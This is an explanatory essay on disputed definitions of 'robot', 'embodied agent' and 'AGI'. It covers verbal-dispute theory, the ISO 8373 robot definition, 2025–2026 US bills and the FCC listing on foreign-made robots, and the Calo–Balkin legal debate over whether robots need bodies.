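# What counts as a robot, an embodied agent or artificial general intelligence, and how disagreement over the terms affects debate about whether AI needs a body

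## Disagreements about words and disagreements about facts

"Robot", "embodied agent" and "artificial general intelligence" have no agreed definitions. This causes the most trouble in two long-running arguments, over whether artificial intelligence (AI) needs a body to become generally intelligent and whether the dangers of AI come from machines with bodies. In either argument, two people can take opposite sides while agreeing on the facts about every machine they mention, or use the same words while expecting different things to happen.

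In 2017 Brandon Sanders and Ted Sarvata, hosts of the AI risk podcast *Concerning AI*, were running a series on how the narrow AI of the day (systems that each do one kind of task) might lead to human-level AI and beyond. In the description of the second episode, on robots and embodiment, they wrote, "It's possible we never really agreed about what we were talking about", and added that they might need to come back to robots. Their links for the episode covered robots learning to pick things up and the mapping done by the Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner. They listed self-driving cars as an idea for a separate, later episode, although a self-driving car also senses its surroundings and steers itself through them.

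The word "robot" comes from *R.U.R.*, a play that the Czech writer Karel Čapek published in 1920. Čapek credited his brother Josef with coining it from *robota*, Czech for forced labor. The robots in the play are made of artificial living matter, not gears and wiring. A factory mixes the matter in vats and turns it into cheap workers who look human. Most people now use the word for a machine with moving parts that does physical work with some independence, a definition the original robots hardly meet. How much independence a robot needs, and whether a program with no moving parts can be one, are open questions.

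An agent, in AI, is a system that senses its environment and acts on it over time in pursuit of goals, though researchers dispute what else a system needs to qualify. An embodied agent is one with a body, but "having a body" can mean anything from affecting and being affected by an environment to being a living organism. Peter Wolfendale (2021), in *Artificial Bodies and the Promise of Abstraction*, called the meaning of "embodiment" among philosophers "deceptively diverse" and thought that advocates of embodiment share fewer concerns than people suppose. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI with roughly human breadth of ability. Definitions differ on how able the system must be, over what range of tasks, and whether those tasks include physical work such as plumbing.

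### Ambiguity, vagueness and badly drawn definitions

A word is ambiguous when it has several distinct senses. "Robot" can mean a machine on a factory floor or a program with no body. Many websites, for example, have a file called robots.txt, which holds instructions for the software that search engines send to read their pages. "The insurer replaced forty clerks with robots" could describe either kind, and asking the speaker which one they meant clears up the ambiguity.

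Vagueness is a different problem. Asking the speaker what they mean does not resolve it, because a vague word has borderline cases even within a single sense. Suppose everyone agrees to mean by "robot" a machine that senses its surroundings and does physical work without a person steering it. A robot vacuum cleaner fits this definition and a hand drill does not, but it is unclear whether the definition covers an automatic door, a car that keeps its lane while the driver holds the wheel, or a surgical machine that copies a surgeon's hand movements and filters out the tremor. The speaker may have no answer, because the sense they had in mind does not settle these cases, and someone has to decide where to draw the line.

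A definition can be too broad, too narrow, or both at once. Defining a robot as "a programmable metal machine with moving parts" includes office printers but excludes a gripper molded from silicone rubber and the robots in Čapek's play, which aren't made of metal. Whether this is a fault depends on what the definition is for, so anyone who objects that a definition is too broad needs to say for what purpose. A regulator who wants to stop machines from crushing people may be glad to include automatic gates, while an economist counting lost clerical jobs may want to exclude the gates and include the insurer's software.

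### Verbal disputes and the elimination test

The philosopher David Chalmers begins *Verbal Disputes* (2011) with an example from William James. A man walks around a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps to the far side, always facing him, and onlookers disagree about whether he goes round the squirrel. He does if "going round" means being north of the squirrel, then east, south and west of it, but not if it means being in front of the squirrel, then at its side, then behind it. Once the onlookers separate the two meanings, they have nothing left to argue about, because they agreed all along about where the man and the squirrel were.

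Chalmers calls a dispute over a sentence verbal when the parties disagree about the meaning of some expression in it, and the dispute arises wholly because of that disagreement. He thinks it would be too narrow to require that the two sides mean different things by a word, because people often defer to their community about what a word means. Two engineers might both intend "robot" in the sense their profession gives it, though one has misremembered that sense. Arguably they mean the same thing, and one of them is wrong. Yet they could agree completely about the machine in front of them, and their dispute would be as empty as the one about the squirrel. The definition also can't require each side to have a formula for the word, because many people can recognize a robot without being able to define one.

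Whether a question is verbal therefore always depends on what the people arguing over it already agree on. The same sentence can start a dispute about words between one pair of people and a dispute about facts between another.

To find out whether a dispute is wholly verbal, Chalmers proposes the method of elimination. The parties stop using the contested word and any undisputed synonyms, then look for a sentence they still disagree about that is part of the original quarrel. Roughly, a sentence is part of the quarrel if agreeing that it is true would lead reasonable parties to one answer to the original question, and agreeing that it is false would lead them to the other. If they find such a sentence, the dispute was not wholly verbal, and they can argue about that sentence instead. If they find none, the dispute was wholly verbal. For example, people who disagree about whether O. J. Simpson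 was a murderer can stop using the word "murderer" and still disagree about whether he used a knife on his ex-wife. But when people who disagree about whether Pluto is a planet stop using the word "planet", it is hard to find anything they still dispute, apart from how astronomers ought to use their terms. Chalmers does not count that disagreement, because it bears on Pluto only through the word.

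To see how the test works, suppose Ruth says that a dishwasher is a robot and Omar says that it isn't. They agree on everything the machine does. It fills itself, heats the water, sprays the dishes, senses how cloudy the water has become, runs for longer if the dishes are dirty, and stops. It cannot load itself, and it stays under the counter. Under the test, neither of them may say "robot", "robotic" or "bot". Ruth now says that the machine finishes a household chore unattended, Omar says that it never picks anything up or goes anywhere, and each agrees with the other. If they also agree on further questions, such as whether it could hurt a child or has put anyone out of work, their dispute was wholly verbal, with Ruth applying "robot" to any machine that does a chore unattended and Omar keeping it for machines that handle objects or move around.

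Suppose instead that Ruth and Omar both use "robot" to mean a machine that senses conditions and adjusts to them, but Omar believes this dishwasher runs on a fixed timer. They say the same two sentences, but now they can settle the argument by checking the manual. Real disputes are often mixtures. Ruth and Omar might use the word differently, and one of them might also be wrong about the sensor. Chalmers calls such disputes partly verbal, and here the test is mainly useful for identifying the part worth investigating.

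Chalmers's shortcut for questions of the form "What is X?" is the subscript gambit, which bans the disputed word and replaces it with two stipulated ones. Here, robot₁ can mean a machine that does a chore unattended, and robot₂ a machine that handles objects or moves around. Ruth and Omar can both accept that the dishwasher is a robot₁ but not a robot₂. If someone objects that they still haven't established which of these is *really* a robot, Chalmers's reply is that this is now a question about usage or people's concepts, which linguists and psychologists can study, and that answering it would add nothing to what Ruth and Omar know about dishwashers.

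Writers on AI sometimes do the same thing without the subscripts. *robot [ roh-bot ] (noun)* (2024), a blog post on robotics and AI research, separates "disembodied AGI" from "robotic AGI". It argues that both should arrive at roughly the same time, assuming that robotics poses the same engineering and infrastructure problems as large language models (AI systems trained on huge amounts of text). This is a factual claim that a reader may think false, but it would be difficult to state if "AGI" were a single undivided term.

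Chalmers offers the test as a rule of thumb, and it has limits. The replacement sentences may contain another disputed word ("unattended" could easily be one), in which case the parties repeat the procedure on that word. A few words may also be so basic that people cannot express a real disagreement without them. Chalmers's example is a language whose only moral word is "good". "Robot" is very unlikely to be that basic, since English has many other ways to describe a machine.

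In AI risk circles the technique is better known from an earlier blog post, *Taboo Your Words* (2008), by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI. The post is named after a party game in which players must get a partner to guess a word without saying it. In his example, Albert says that a tree falling in a deserted forest makes a sound, and Barry says that it doesn't. When neither may use the word "sound", Albert says that the tree produces acoustic vibrations and Barry says that it produces no auditory experience, so they no longer contradict each other. On LessWrong, an online forum with a long history of discussing AI risk, the technique is called *Rationalist Taboo*.

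Yudkowsky also warns of the reverse case, in which a shared word hides a disagreement. He guessed that if a group of futurists were asked whether AI will exist within thirty years, at least half would say yes and congratulate each other. If they were asked to describe what they expect to see, without words like "computers" or "think", "quite a conflict of expectations" might emerge. This was a guess about an imaginary group. The mechanism is still plausible, and false agreement is probably harder to catch than a verbal dispute, since people who believe they agree have little reason to check.

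The two versions of the test differ in ways that affect their results. Yudkowsky advises against coining a replacement word, which the subscript gambit does. Yudkowsky also tells people to describe "outward observables and interior mechanisms", while Chalmers allows the remaining disagreement to be moral. In Chalmers's main philosophical example, a dispute over free will may turn out to be a dispute over moral responsibility. Two people might agree on everything a machine in a nursing home does and will do, and still disagree about whether it is right to leave a frightened patient alone with it. Someone who looked only for conflicting predictions would miss this disagreement about values.

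### Disputes over how a word should be used

If the test shows that the dispute was about a word, the usual conclusion, as Cohnitz (2020) describes it in *Verbal Disputes and Deep Conceptual Disagreements*, is to declare the dispute over. But Chalmers points out that what counts as "murder" or "marriage" may in some sense be a verbal question, and the answer can still seriously affect people's lives. Contracts and promises also depend on words. Chalmers reserves "merely verbal" for cases in which nothing important depends on the usage.

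In *Disagreement and the Semantics of Normative and Evaluative Terms*, the philosophers David Plunkett and Tim Sundell (2013) argue that people who use a word in different senses may still have a genuine disagreement about how the word should be used. They call this a metalinguistic negotiation. One of their examples is a heated argument on sports radio over whether the racehorse Secretariat belonged on a list of the century's greatest athletes. Both sides knew how fast the horse was and which races it had won. Plunkett and Sundell interpret each side as arguing for its own concept of an athlete, perhaps because they disagreed about whether a horse can deserve that kind of honor.

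In a more serious example, one speaker says that waterboarding is torture, following a United Nations definition that covers severe physical or mental suffering inflicted to punish or to get information. Another says that it is not, following a former US Justice Department practice that required pain at the level of death, organ failure or lasting impairment of a significant bodily function. Each statement may be true in its speaker's own sense, but the speakers still disagree about which definition should govern the treatment of prisoners, and that disagreement is worth arguing about.

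Whether a dishwasher counts as a robot can also have practical consequences. Suppose a city offers disabled residents a grant toward the cost of a "household robot". Ruth applies for a dishwasher, and Omar, who runs the scheme, turns her down. They still agree about everything the appliance does, but the grant depends on whether it counts as a robot. A later paper, Plunkett and Sundell (2023), *Varieties of Metalinguistic Negotiation*, helps separate the questions they might be arguing about. They may disagree about what "robot" means in the rule as it stands, which is a descriptive dispute about language, and they can look at how the city has used the term. Or they may be negotiating what the word should mean in the rule, which evidence about past usage will not decide.

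The elimination test is still useful here, as long as people don't stop once they have concluded that the dispute is verbal. Ruth and Omar can put the word aside and ask whether the city should help disabled residents to buy dishwashers, which is a better question than their original one and is about public money. Some effects of a word are harder to remove by rephrasing the question, because they come from how people react to the word itself. Plunkett and Sundell describe two cooks who argue over whether a chili is "spicy" even though they agree on exactly how it tastes. Once both accept the label, neither is likely to add more spice, though nothing in the meaning of "spicy" forbids it. "Robot" can have a similar effect. A headline about a robot injuring a worker will probably draw more attention than one about an automatic gate, even if the machine is the same, so people who want such accidents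 to get more or less attention have a reason to argue over the label.

It is uncertain how many disputes fit this pattern. Plunkett and Sundell say they have rarely tried to prove that a particular dispute is a metalinguistic negotiation, only that the reading is plausible. Teresa Marques raises a more basic objection in *What Metalinguistic Negotiations Can't Do*, arguing that negotiating over a word is neither necessary nor sufficient for a genuine dispute about values. The grant scheme shows why someone might think so. If Ruth believes that the city owes its disabled residents help with housework and Omar believes that it doesn't, they disagree even if neither ever says "robot", and a compromise on the wording of the rule would not resolve their disagreement.

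## The ISO standard and two US bills: written definitions of a robot

A city that pays grants for household robots needs a definition of "robot" in its rules, and whoever drafts them will probably look for an existing one. The obvious candidate is in ISO 8373, a robotics vocabulary from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a federation of national standards bodies. ISO wrote it so that engineers working on its other robotics standards would use terms consistently. Some people who draft laws also start from it, though ISO didn't write it for legislators.

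### The ISO definition clause by clause

In the third edition, ISO (2021) defines a robot as a "programmed actuated mechanism with a degree of autonomy to perform locomotion, manipulation or positioning". A program must control the machine, which excludes a hand drill. The machine must also have actuators, which are parts that turn electrical, hydraulic or other energy into motion, such as a motor in a joint. It must use that motion to move around, handle things or put something in a particular position.

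The clause about autonomy causes most of the difficulty. ISO defines autonomy as the "ability to perform intended tasks based on current state and sensing, without human intervention". Its definition of a robot therefore requires sensing only as part of autonomy, whereas the sense-process-act definition lists sensing separately. A robot needs "a degree" of autonomy, but ISO sets no minimum. In a note, ISO suggests judging the degree for each application by how good the machine's decisions are and how independent it is of people, and mentions a technical report with metrics for medical electrical equipment.

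ISO has a separate term, "robotic device", for mechanisms developed with robotic technology that lack some characteristic of a robot. One example is an unpowered exoskeleton, which has no actuators. Another is a teleoperated manipulator, an arm that a person controls from a distance, which presumably lacks the required autonomy. An arm that handles nuclear waste by copying an operator's hand movements is therefore not a robot in ISO's sense, even if the people who work with it call it one.

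ISO is preparing a fourth edition of the standard. The draft dated December 11 (ISO, 2025) keeps the definitions of robot and autonomy word for word and barely changes that of robotic device. The relevant changes are in the notes. The 2021 edition lists manipulators, mobile platforms and wearable robots as examples of how robots are built. The draft turns these examples into a classification, in which a robot can be any of the three or a combination, and adds a second classification by intended use (industrial, service or medical). It still sets no minimum for autonomy. In June 2026, ISO listed the draft as being in the enquiry phase, when national members vote and comment on it. The 2021 edition was still the published one, marked "to be revised".

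### Six machines under the ISO definition

A robot vacuum cleaner clearly meets every clause, because it drives itself around, senses walls and furniture, and cleans without help. ISO lists cleaning among the tasks of service robots.

The autonomy clause makes a welding arm in a car factory hard to classify. A traditional arm repeats the same path whether or not a car is in front of it, and may sense only the positions of its own joints. If that counts as acting on "current state and sensing", the arm has a little autonomy; otherwise, one of the most familiar kinds of robot fails the general definition. ISO avoids this problem with a separate entry for "industrial robot", which doesn't mention autonomy and requires an automatically controlled, reprogrammable, multipurpose manipulator that is programmable in three or more axes. The entries for service and medical robots both begin with the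 word "robot", so those machines must meet the autonomy clause.

Whether a washing machine counts as a robot under the ISO definition depends on the last clause. The machine has a program and a motor, and many models weigh the load and adjust the water automatically. It doesn't travel, so it qualifies only if tumbling clothes counts as manipulation or positioning, and the text doesn't settle that. Most people would say it doesn't count, because the machine never takes hold of a sock or puts it anywhere in particular. But ISO's entry for "manipulator" requires only powered segments that are jointed or slide relative to one another, and a drum turning inside a housing arguably qualifies. Ruth and Omar could both read the standard and still disagree about the washing machine, as they did about the dishwasher.

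A self-driving car is a robot under the ISO definition, because it meets every clause and there is no exception for vehicles, though some people would never call it one. A car that only keeps its lane is a borderline case, because it is unclear whether doing one task by sensing amounts to "a degree of autonomy".

Autonomy also determines how ISO would classify a surgical system whose instruments copy the surgeon's hand movements. This is a teleoperated manipulator, so ISO would call it a robotic device, although hospitals advertise the operations as robotic surgery. If the software also filters out the surgeon's tremor or stops an instrument at a boundary, the machine does something the surgeon did not command. The metrics for medical equipment might help to rank such systems by autonomy, but ISO sets no threshold at which a robotic device becomes a robot.

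A chatbot is not an "actuated mechanism", as the ISO definition requires, because it has no moving parts of its own. If someone uses it to control a robot arm, it becomes part of a robot, because ISO counts the control system, including its software, as part of the robot.

Gaps like these probably do little harm in a vocabulary for engineers, who can specify in each standard which machines it covers. They matter more in a law that bans buying or selling something.

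### Two bills about robots with legs

In November 2025 U.S. Senators Bill Cassidy and Chris Coons introduced the *Humanoid ROBOT Act of 2025*. Its stated purpose is to reduce the national security risk from humanoid robots produced in certain countries. The bill would bar federal agencies from buying humanoid robots that companies tied to China or another "country of concern" had designed, tested, developed or manufactured, and would bar contractors from using them on federal work. The Secretary of Defense could waive the ban for national security or research. The bill would also subject investments from those countries in American makers of humanoids to government review. It went to the Senate banking committee and was still there in June 2026, according to the bill tracker PolicySoup's *S. 3275 (119th) Bill Overview*.

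The bill defines a humanoid robot as an autonomous or semi-autonomous machine that meets four conditions. It must use integrated AI. It must be able to perform tasks associated with human activities and to communicate interactively, using language processing to understand spoken or written commands. Its body must simulate the human form, "including a head, torso, arms, and legs", or have "any configuration that resembles a human silhouette".

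Because a machine has to meet all four conditions, a manufacturer could escape the ban by removing one feature. A walking humanoid that takes orders only through buttons in an app doesn't understand verbal or written commands, so it would fall outside the definition even with all its cameras and microphones. A humanoid that a person steers the whole time from another country would arguably fall outside it too, since it is neither autonomous nor semi-autonomous, yet it may be a greater espionage risk than an autonomous one. The definition may also be too broad, covering things its sponsors had no reason to think about. The bill sets no minimum size, and a talking doll that runs a chatbot and waves its arms has a human silhouette, follows spoken commands, and holds conversations, which is a human activity.

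The *GUARD Act of 2026*, which Representative John Moolenaar and two colleagues introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in June 2026, would affect the whole American market. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) has to authorize most electronic devices before anyone can import or sell them in the United States. It cannot authorize new equipment on the Covered List, which names communications equipment that the government considers an unacceptable security risk. The bill would give a national security agency a year to decide whether humanoid and four-legged robots from companies tied to countries of concern pose such a risk. If no agency decided in time, the FCC would have to add all of these robots to the list.

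This bill defines a "humanoid or quadruped robot" as a mechanical device that "uses 2 or 4 articulated limbs" to move on the ground and operates at a distance from a human operator. The definition does not describe a human shape. The device can act autonomously, follow commands, or both, so a teleoperated machine counts. The definition also covers any external device designed to control such a machine, so even a handheld remote control is legally a humanoid or quadruped robot under the bill. This departs from ordinary usage, but including controllers makes sense because someone who takes over the remote control can take over the robot.

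A House subcommittee held a hearing on the bill on July 22, 2026. In *Testimony of Michael Robbins* (2026), the head of the Association for Uncrewed Vehicle Systems International, a nonprofit that promotes drones and robots, strongly supported it. According to Cleary Trade Watch's *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Robotics, Power Inverters to Covered List* (2026), the House passed a defense bill the same day containing a different "GUARD Act", which would stop the Defense Department from buying humanoid robots from foreign adversaries. Both GUARD Acts address concerns about China, but they have separate definitions and penalties.

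### Wheels, six legs and the same cameras

Counting legs is a poor way to define these robots, because a robot's legs have little to do with whether it can spy on anyone. *Nobody Knows What a Robot Is*, a July 2026 post by Emerson Alden and Amelia Michael for the Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, applies both bills to machines with two arms on a wheeled base. People in the industry sometimes call these machines mermaids, and several companies make them, including the Chinese firms AGIBOT and Unitree. Courts would have to decide whether such a machine "resembles a human silhouette" under the Senate bill. The House bill clearly excludes it because it moves on wheels. The House bill also excludes six-legged robots, and the Senate bill almost certainly does too.

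Alden and Michael point out that the wheeled machines are as capable of leaking data or letting in a remote intruder as any two-legged humanoid. If the bills are meant to keep hostile governments from watching Americans through robots, both definitions are too narrow. But that may not be their only purpose. IANS's *US lawmakers target Chinese robots over security* (2026) reports Robbins's argument that China is using the strategy that won it the drone market, and that the market for humanoids and quadrupeds is still relatively new. Someone mainly worried about losing a young industry has more reason to name its products. Even then, leaving out the wheeled machines is hard to defend, since a warehouse that wants two arms and a camera could buy either kind.

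On July 28, twelve days after the post, the FCC put foreign-made "advanced robotic devices" on the Covered List without waiting for either bill. Its notice, *Addition of Foreign-Produced Power Inverters and Advanced Robotic Devices* (2026), adopted a definition from a group of executive agencies that the White House had convened. According to the law firm Steptoe's *FCC Adds Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List*, the definition covers a mobile machine that can move on the ground, operates at a distance from a person, and weighs more than 4.4 pounds, including any docking station. The machine must also have a sensor that perceives its surroundings, a network connection of at least 200 kilobits per second, and software that controls its movement, perception or data collection. The definition doesn't specify a number of limbs, and it excludes self-driving and other connected cars, drones,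 medical devices and fixed industrial arms.

This definition fits the stated risk better than either bill's. The agencies worried that people could steal data from robots or commandeer them, and doing either usually requires the robot to have a sensor, a connection and software. The weight limit is the least convincing part, since a four-pound robot can carry the same camera as a five-pound one, but it does exempt many toys. Defining robots by sensors instead of limbs also brought in many machines that nobody would call humanoid. CBS News' *Humanoid robot imports banned as U.S. targets Chinese products* (2026) presented the measure as a ban on humanoids and robot dogs, and a reader could easily have missed that it also applied to new models of robot vacuum cleaner.

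Alden and Michael had used robot vacuums as their example of a machine that a careless definition might regulate by accident, but the FCC's listing probably covers them deliberately. The law firm Sidley, in *FCC Adds All Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026), calls consumer devices "intended targets rather than collateral", because the agencies relied partly on a security flaw that had exposed camera feeds and floor plans from thousands of household robots. K&L Gates' *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026) puts the reported number at up to 7,000. Covering vacuums would be strange if the law were only about warehouse machines, but it makes sense if the concern is cameras that move around people's homes.

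The bills would cover some sales and robots that the listing does not. The listing applies to new models from any foreign country, including allies, but the FCC (2026) said in a fact sheet that it does not affect sales to the federal government, which the Senate bill would restrict. The listing also depends on where a robot and its components come from, while the House bill depends on who makes the robot. A robot built in a Chinese-owned factory in Ohio with enough American parts could therefore satisfy the FCC's rule and still come under the House bill.

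### The Foundation for American Innovation's two axes

Alden and Michael's post accompanied a set of definitions for legislators to copy into bills. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Two Axes of Robot Classification* (2026) separates a robot's body from the software that controls it and defines each without reference to the other.

To classify bodies, the foundation starts from ISO's vocabulary but removes autonomy from the definition of a robot. It defines a robot as a programmable, actuated mechanical system designed for manipulation, locomotion or both. If the system moves around, it must do so only by contact with the ground, and motor vehicles are excluded. The foundation then divides robots by how they handle objects and how they travel, and calls a machine that does both a mobile manipulation robot.

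It distinguishes motions, actions and tasks in control systems. Bending an elbow is a motion, picking up a box is an action made of several motions, and stocking a shelf is a task made of several actions. In a non-autonomous system, a person plans both the motions and the actions, beforehand in a script or live by remote control. A low-autonomy system plans its own motions, for example to get around an obstacle, but chooses among sequences of actions that people specified in advance. A high-autonomy system also plans its own actions. If someone tells it to load the dishwasher, it decides which plates to pick up and where to put them.

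A legislator can combine the two, for example by writing a rule for mobile manipulation robots with high-autonomy control systems. The table below compares the foundation's terms for machines with those in the two bills and the FCC listing. It covers only the kind of machine, not who made it or where.

| Machine | Humanoid ROBOT Act | GUARD Act (H.R. 9129) | FCC listing | Foundation's term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
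| Two-legged humanoid | Yes, if it uses AI and understands language | Yes | Yes | Bipedal mobile manipulation robot |
| Two arms on wheels | Unclear | No | Yes | Wheeled mobile manipulation robot |
| Six-legged walker | No | No | Yes | Quadrupedal robot |
| Robot vacuum | No | No | Yes, if connected and over 4.4 lb | Wheeled robot |
| Factory welding arm, fixed in place | No | No | No | Articulated robot |
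| Surgical system steered by a surgeon | No | No | No | Manipulation robot, non-autonomous |
| Self-driving car | No | No | No | Not a robot |
| Chatbot | No | No | No | Not a robot |

The foundation's definitions classify both machines that escaped the bills. They cover the six-legged walker by stipulating that "quadrupedal" means having more than two legs. The surgical system, which ISO excludes because it lacks autonomy, counts as a robot here, while the self-driving car, which ISO includes, does not. The foundation and ISO don't disagree about what either machine can do, so a dispute over which of them is right about the car would be only about words. Whether a washing machine counts still depends on what "manipulation" means, although the foundation's narrower term, "manipulation robot", requires a tool at the end of a mechanism and would probably exclude it. 3D printers do count as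 robots, and the foundation warns legislators to use a narrower term if they don't want to regulate them.

Alden and Michael subtitle their post "Regulate autonomy, not anatomy". They think legislators use body shape as a stand-in for autonomy because ISO offers so little help in measuring autonomy. Their advice is good for a law about machines making bad decisions, but less so for the bills they criticize, because the security risk they describe doesn't depend on autonomy either. A non-autonomous robot steered by remote control can send video abroad, and the hacked household robots did not need to plan complex tasks to expose their owners' floor plans. A ban on foreign robots with high-autonomy control systems would have missed many of the machines that worried the agencies. The risk of spying depends on a robot's sensors and connections, which neither axis measures.

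Autonomy is also difficult to check at a border. The foundation notes that a software change can move the same machine from one level to another. It suggests that a law could instead cover hardware capable of running a high-autonomy system, but adds that action planning could in theory run on remote servers. If so, almost any robot with actuators and a decent internet connection might be capable of high autonomy, and the category would be of little use.

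### Whether legislators should define robots at all

In *You Might Be a Robot* (2020), the legal scholars Bryan Casey and Mark Lemley argue that searching for a better definition is a mistake. They think the technologies vary so much and change so fast that there may be no right definition, and that even a careful one is likely to soon become too broad, too narrow or irrelevant.

One of Casey and Lemley's examples of a flawed law is California's attempt to deal with social media bots of the kind that foreign influence campaigns use. The state defined a bot, roughly, as an automated online account whose posts or actions are all or nearly all not the result of a person. Casey and Lemley warn that this definition could cover ordinary phone users. Someone whose account mostly publishes automatic updates from a running app, for instance, might qualify without ever having deceived anyone. The federal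 safety standards for motor vehicles, by contrast, were too narrow. When Casey and Lemley wrote, the standards were written on the assumption that only humans drive, which risked keeping self-driving cars off the road even if they turned out to be the safest drivers.

Their first recommendation is to regulate "verbs, not nouns", meaning conduct rather than kinds of thing. A law against secretly sending video from people's homes to a foreign government would apply equally to a humanoid, a vacuum cleaner and a doorbell, so nobody would need to decide which of them is a robot. Where a law must single out robots, they want decisions made case by case, an approach they call Turing's Razor after the computer scientist Alan Turing. They offer six functional criteria for these decisions, which they compare to knowing a thing when one sees it, and argue that courts are generally better placed than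 legislators to apply them. A judge has a particular machine and complaint to consider. If there must be a written definition, they want a short-lived one written by regulators, who can change it more easily than a legislature can.

Regulating conduct works best when the harm is visible and the person responsible is within reach of the law. The sponsors of the robot bills fear that a foreign government might one day take control of machines already inside American buildings. Punishing the act afterwards would be little use if the people responsible were abroad, so a government that takes this threat seriously has to decide in advance which machines to keep out. To do that, it has to define them, even if only as "connected machines with a camera".

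People also need to know beforehand which rules bind them. A company may spend years designing a robot, and it can't plan for a test that a judge will apply only after the robot has gone on sale. American courts can strike down a criminal law as too vague if ordinary people can't tell what it forbids, and case-by-case judgments of what is a robot would come close to that problem if a prison sentence depended on them. The FCC's rules raise a milder form of the difficulty, because anyone applying for authorization has to certify that the device is not on the Covered List. A manufacturer can weigh its machine and measure the connection speed, but it could hardly certify whether a court would call the machine a robot.

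Casey and Lemley's fallback is a temporary definition from a regulator, which answers much of this objection. The FCC listing is close to what they recommend. The Department of War can exempt a single device or a whole class, and the FCC updated its published guidance within a month, as Crowell & Moring's *FCC Clarifies Covered List for Power Inverters and Advanced Robotic Devices* (2026) reports. But a definition that officials can change quickly gives people less time to prepare. The listing took effect the day the FCC announced it, and according to Sidley, a robot already developed, or even in a warehouse, got no protection if its authorization had not yet come through.

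## Calo and Balkin: whether a robot needs a body

The two bills and the FCC listing differ on legs and sensors, but in all three a robot is assumed to be a physical machine. Two American law professors debated how much that should matter to the law. Ryan Calo (2015), in *Robotics and the Lessons of Cyberlaw*, named having a body as one of three qualities that would make robots hard for the law to handle. Jack Balkin (2015), in *The Path of Robotics Law*, accepted most of Calo's examples but did not think the body caused the difficulty.

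Calo and Balkin both drew on cyberlaw, which developed in the 1990s around legal questions about the Internet. Calo asked how a new technology differs from earlier ones, and then which legal rules it will strain. He wrote about robots that companies were already selling or could soon sell, and set aside conscious machines.

### The laptop, the toy car and the talking room

Calo starts by defining a robot as a mechanical object that senses the world, processes what it senses, and acts on the world, a definition on which he finds some consensus. A system needs all three abilities. A laptop with a camera can sense and process, but it doesn't act on its surroundings. A remote-control car with a camera senses and moves, but the person holding the controls does the processing.

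Each ability comes in degrees, so machines that people steer from a distance can count as robots. Calo's examples are NASA's Mars rover, the Da Vinci surgical system and the Predator B drone. A person sees through the machine's sensors and controls its movements, but the machine also does some processing. The rover may reject a command that would send it over a cliff, and pilots can fly some military drones by clicking a point on a map. ISO, by contrast, lists a teleoperated manipulator as a robotic device, not a robot.

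Acting is the hardest of the three to define, because it is unclear whether a machine can act without moving anything. If lighting up a screen counts as acting, a smartphone is a robot. Yet flashing lights can trigger epileptic seizures, and people sometimes act just by speaking, as when they agree to a contract. Calo's working assumption is that a system acts to the extent that it changes its environment directly, and that merely providing information in a form people can understand doesn't count.

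He then tests this on an imaginary room. A program projects the figure of a person who seems to walk around, and it interacts with visitors through sensors and speakers. It also has a line of credit and can order takeout. Calo thinks it would take "a somewhat arbitrary purism" to deny that this system acts on the world. He still holds that a robot in the fullest sense is a physical object that can exert force, but he allows that some virtual systems may count as robots.

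The example depends heavily on the word "directly". When the program orders noodles, it only sends a message. A cook makes the noodles and a courier brings them, much as a driver might turn the wheel after hearing a warning beep. The difference seems to be that the order creates a debt whether or not anyone thinks it was a good idea, while the driver can ignore the beep. If so, the room acts because of contract law, and the projected body contributes little.

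Calo acknowledges that the line between informing and acting is blurred. Some luxury cars alert a driver who drifts out of a lane, and others push back through the steering wheel. In a footnote, he describes a colleague who dropped and broke a phone because a spider seemed to be running across it. The spider was an image in an exterminator's advertisement, so merely displaying something on a screen led to physical damage.

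This distinction matters to courts because American product liability law generally covers only tangible products. A publisher does not face a product liability claim when its encyclopedia of mushrooms is wrong about which are poisonous, since the book only provides information. It is less clear how a court should treat faulty software that controls a machine.

### Embodiment, emergence and social valence

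Calo uses "embodiment" to mean that robots generally have a physical presence through which they can hurt people and damage property. Bullets can do that too, but a robot runs on software, which may have many authors and whose effects are hard to predict, so two robots that look identical can behave quite differently. Robots combine the easy spread of data with the capacity for physical harm, arguably for the first time.

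This matters because American courts, under the economic loss doctrine, have often refused to let people sue over purely financial losses, including lost data. Calo writes that nobody would think of suing Microsoft because Word froze and destroyed a manuscript. In 1996 Congress also protected Internet platforms from liability for what their users say. These limits helped the software industry grow, but the economic loss doctrine doesn't apply to physical harm, and Calo expects the limits to come under pressure once the same kind of code can injure people.

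Calo uses "emergence" to mean useful behavior that nobody can predict in detail. He prefers it to "autonomy", which ISO has so much difficulty with, because "autonomy" suggests that the machine decides or intends something. A robot told to deliver a package might do it in an unexpected way that badly injures someone. Criminal liability depends on what the defendant intended or knew, and negligence on what the defendant should have foreseen. If the robot's owner neither intended the injury nor could have foreseen it, there may be nobody to hold responsible.

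Calo's third quality, "social valence", is people's tendency to respond to robots as if they were alive. Early psychological experiments found that people assign social roles even to shapes moving around on a page. Soldiers have sometimes put themselves at risk to save military robots.

### Balkin's reply

Balkin begins by objecting to the word "embodiment". Computers have always had physical form, as do toasters, and a dropped laptop can break a toe. People who write about robots don't worry about any of this, so Calo can't mean just having a body, or even having one that can injure someone.

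Balkin thinks Calo's underlying concern is harm that comes from how a machine's hardware and software interact with its surroundings. A dropped laptop hurts someone because it is heavy, whereas a delivery robot runs someone over because of its programming. But programmed behavior can also cause emotional or financial harm without a physical body. Balkin points out that several of Calo's own examples of emergence, such as automated trading and computer-generated speech, involve no physical danger, yet a program that destabilizes the securities markets could still be catastrophic.

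Balkin argues that physical injury stands out to lawyers because judges and Congress had already limited liability for the other kinds of harm. If courts had let people recover the value of manuscripts lost to faulty software from the beginning, a robot that breaks a leg might look like one more case of bad software. Whether the robot seems new to lawyers therefore depends partly on existing law.

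For Balkin, any definition therefore depends on its purpose. An engineer with a design problem and a lawyer who wants to know who should pay for an accident will pick out different features of a machine. The features they pick out may also change as people find new uses for the technology. Balkin suggests that thirty years before 2015, people might have said that making calls away from home was essential to a cell phone, but by 2015 this was no longer the main thing people did with one.

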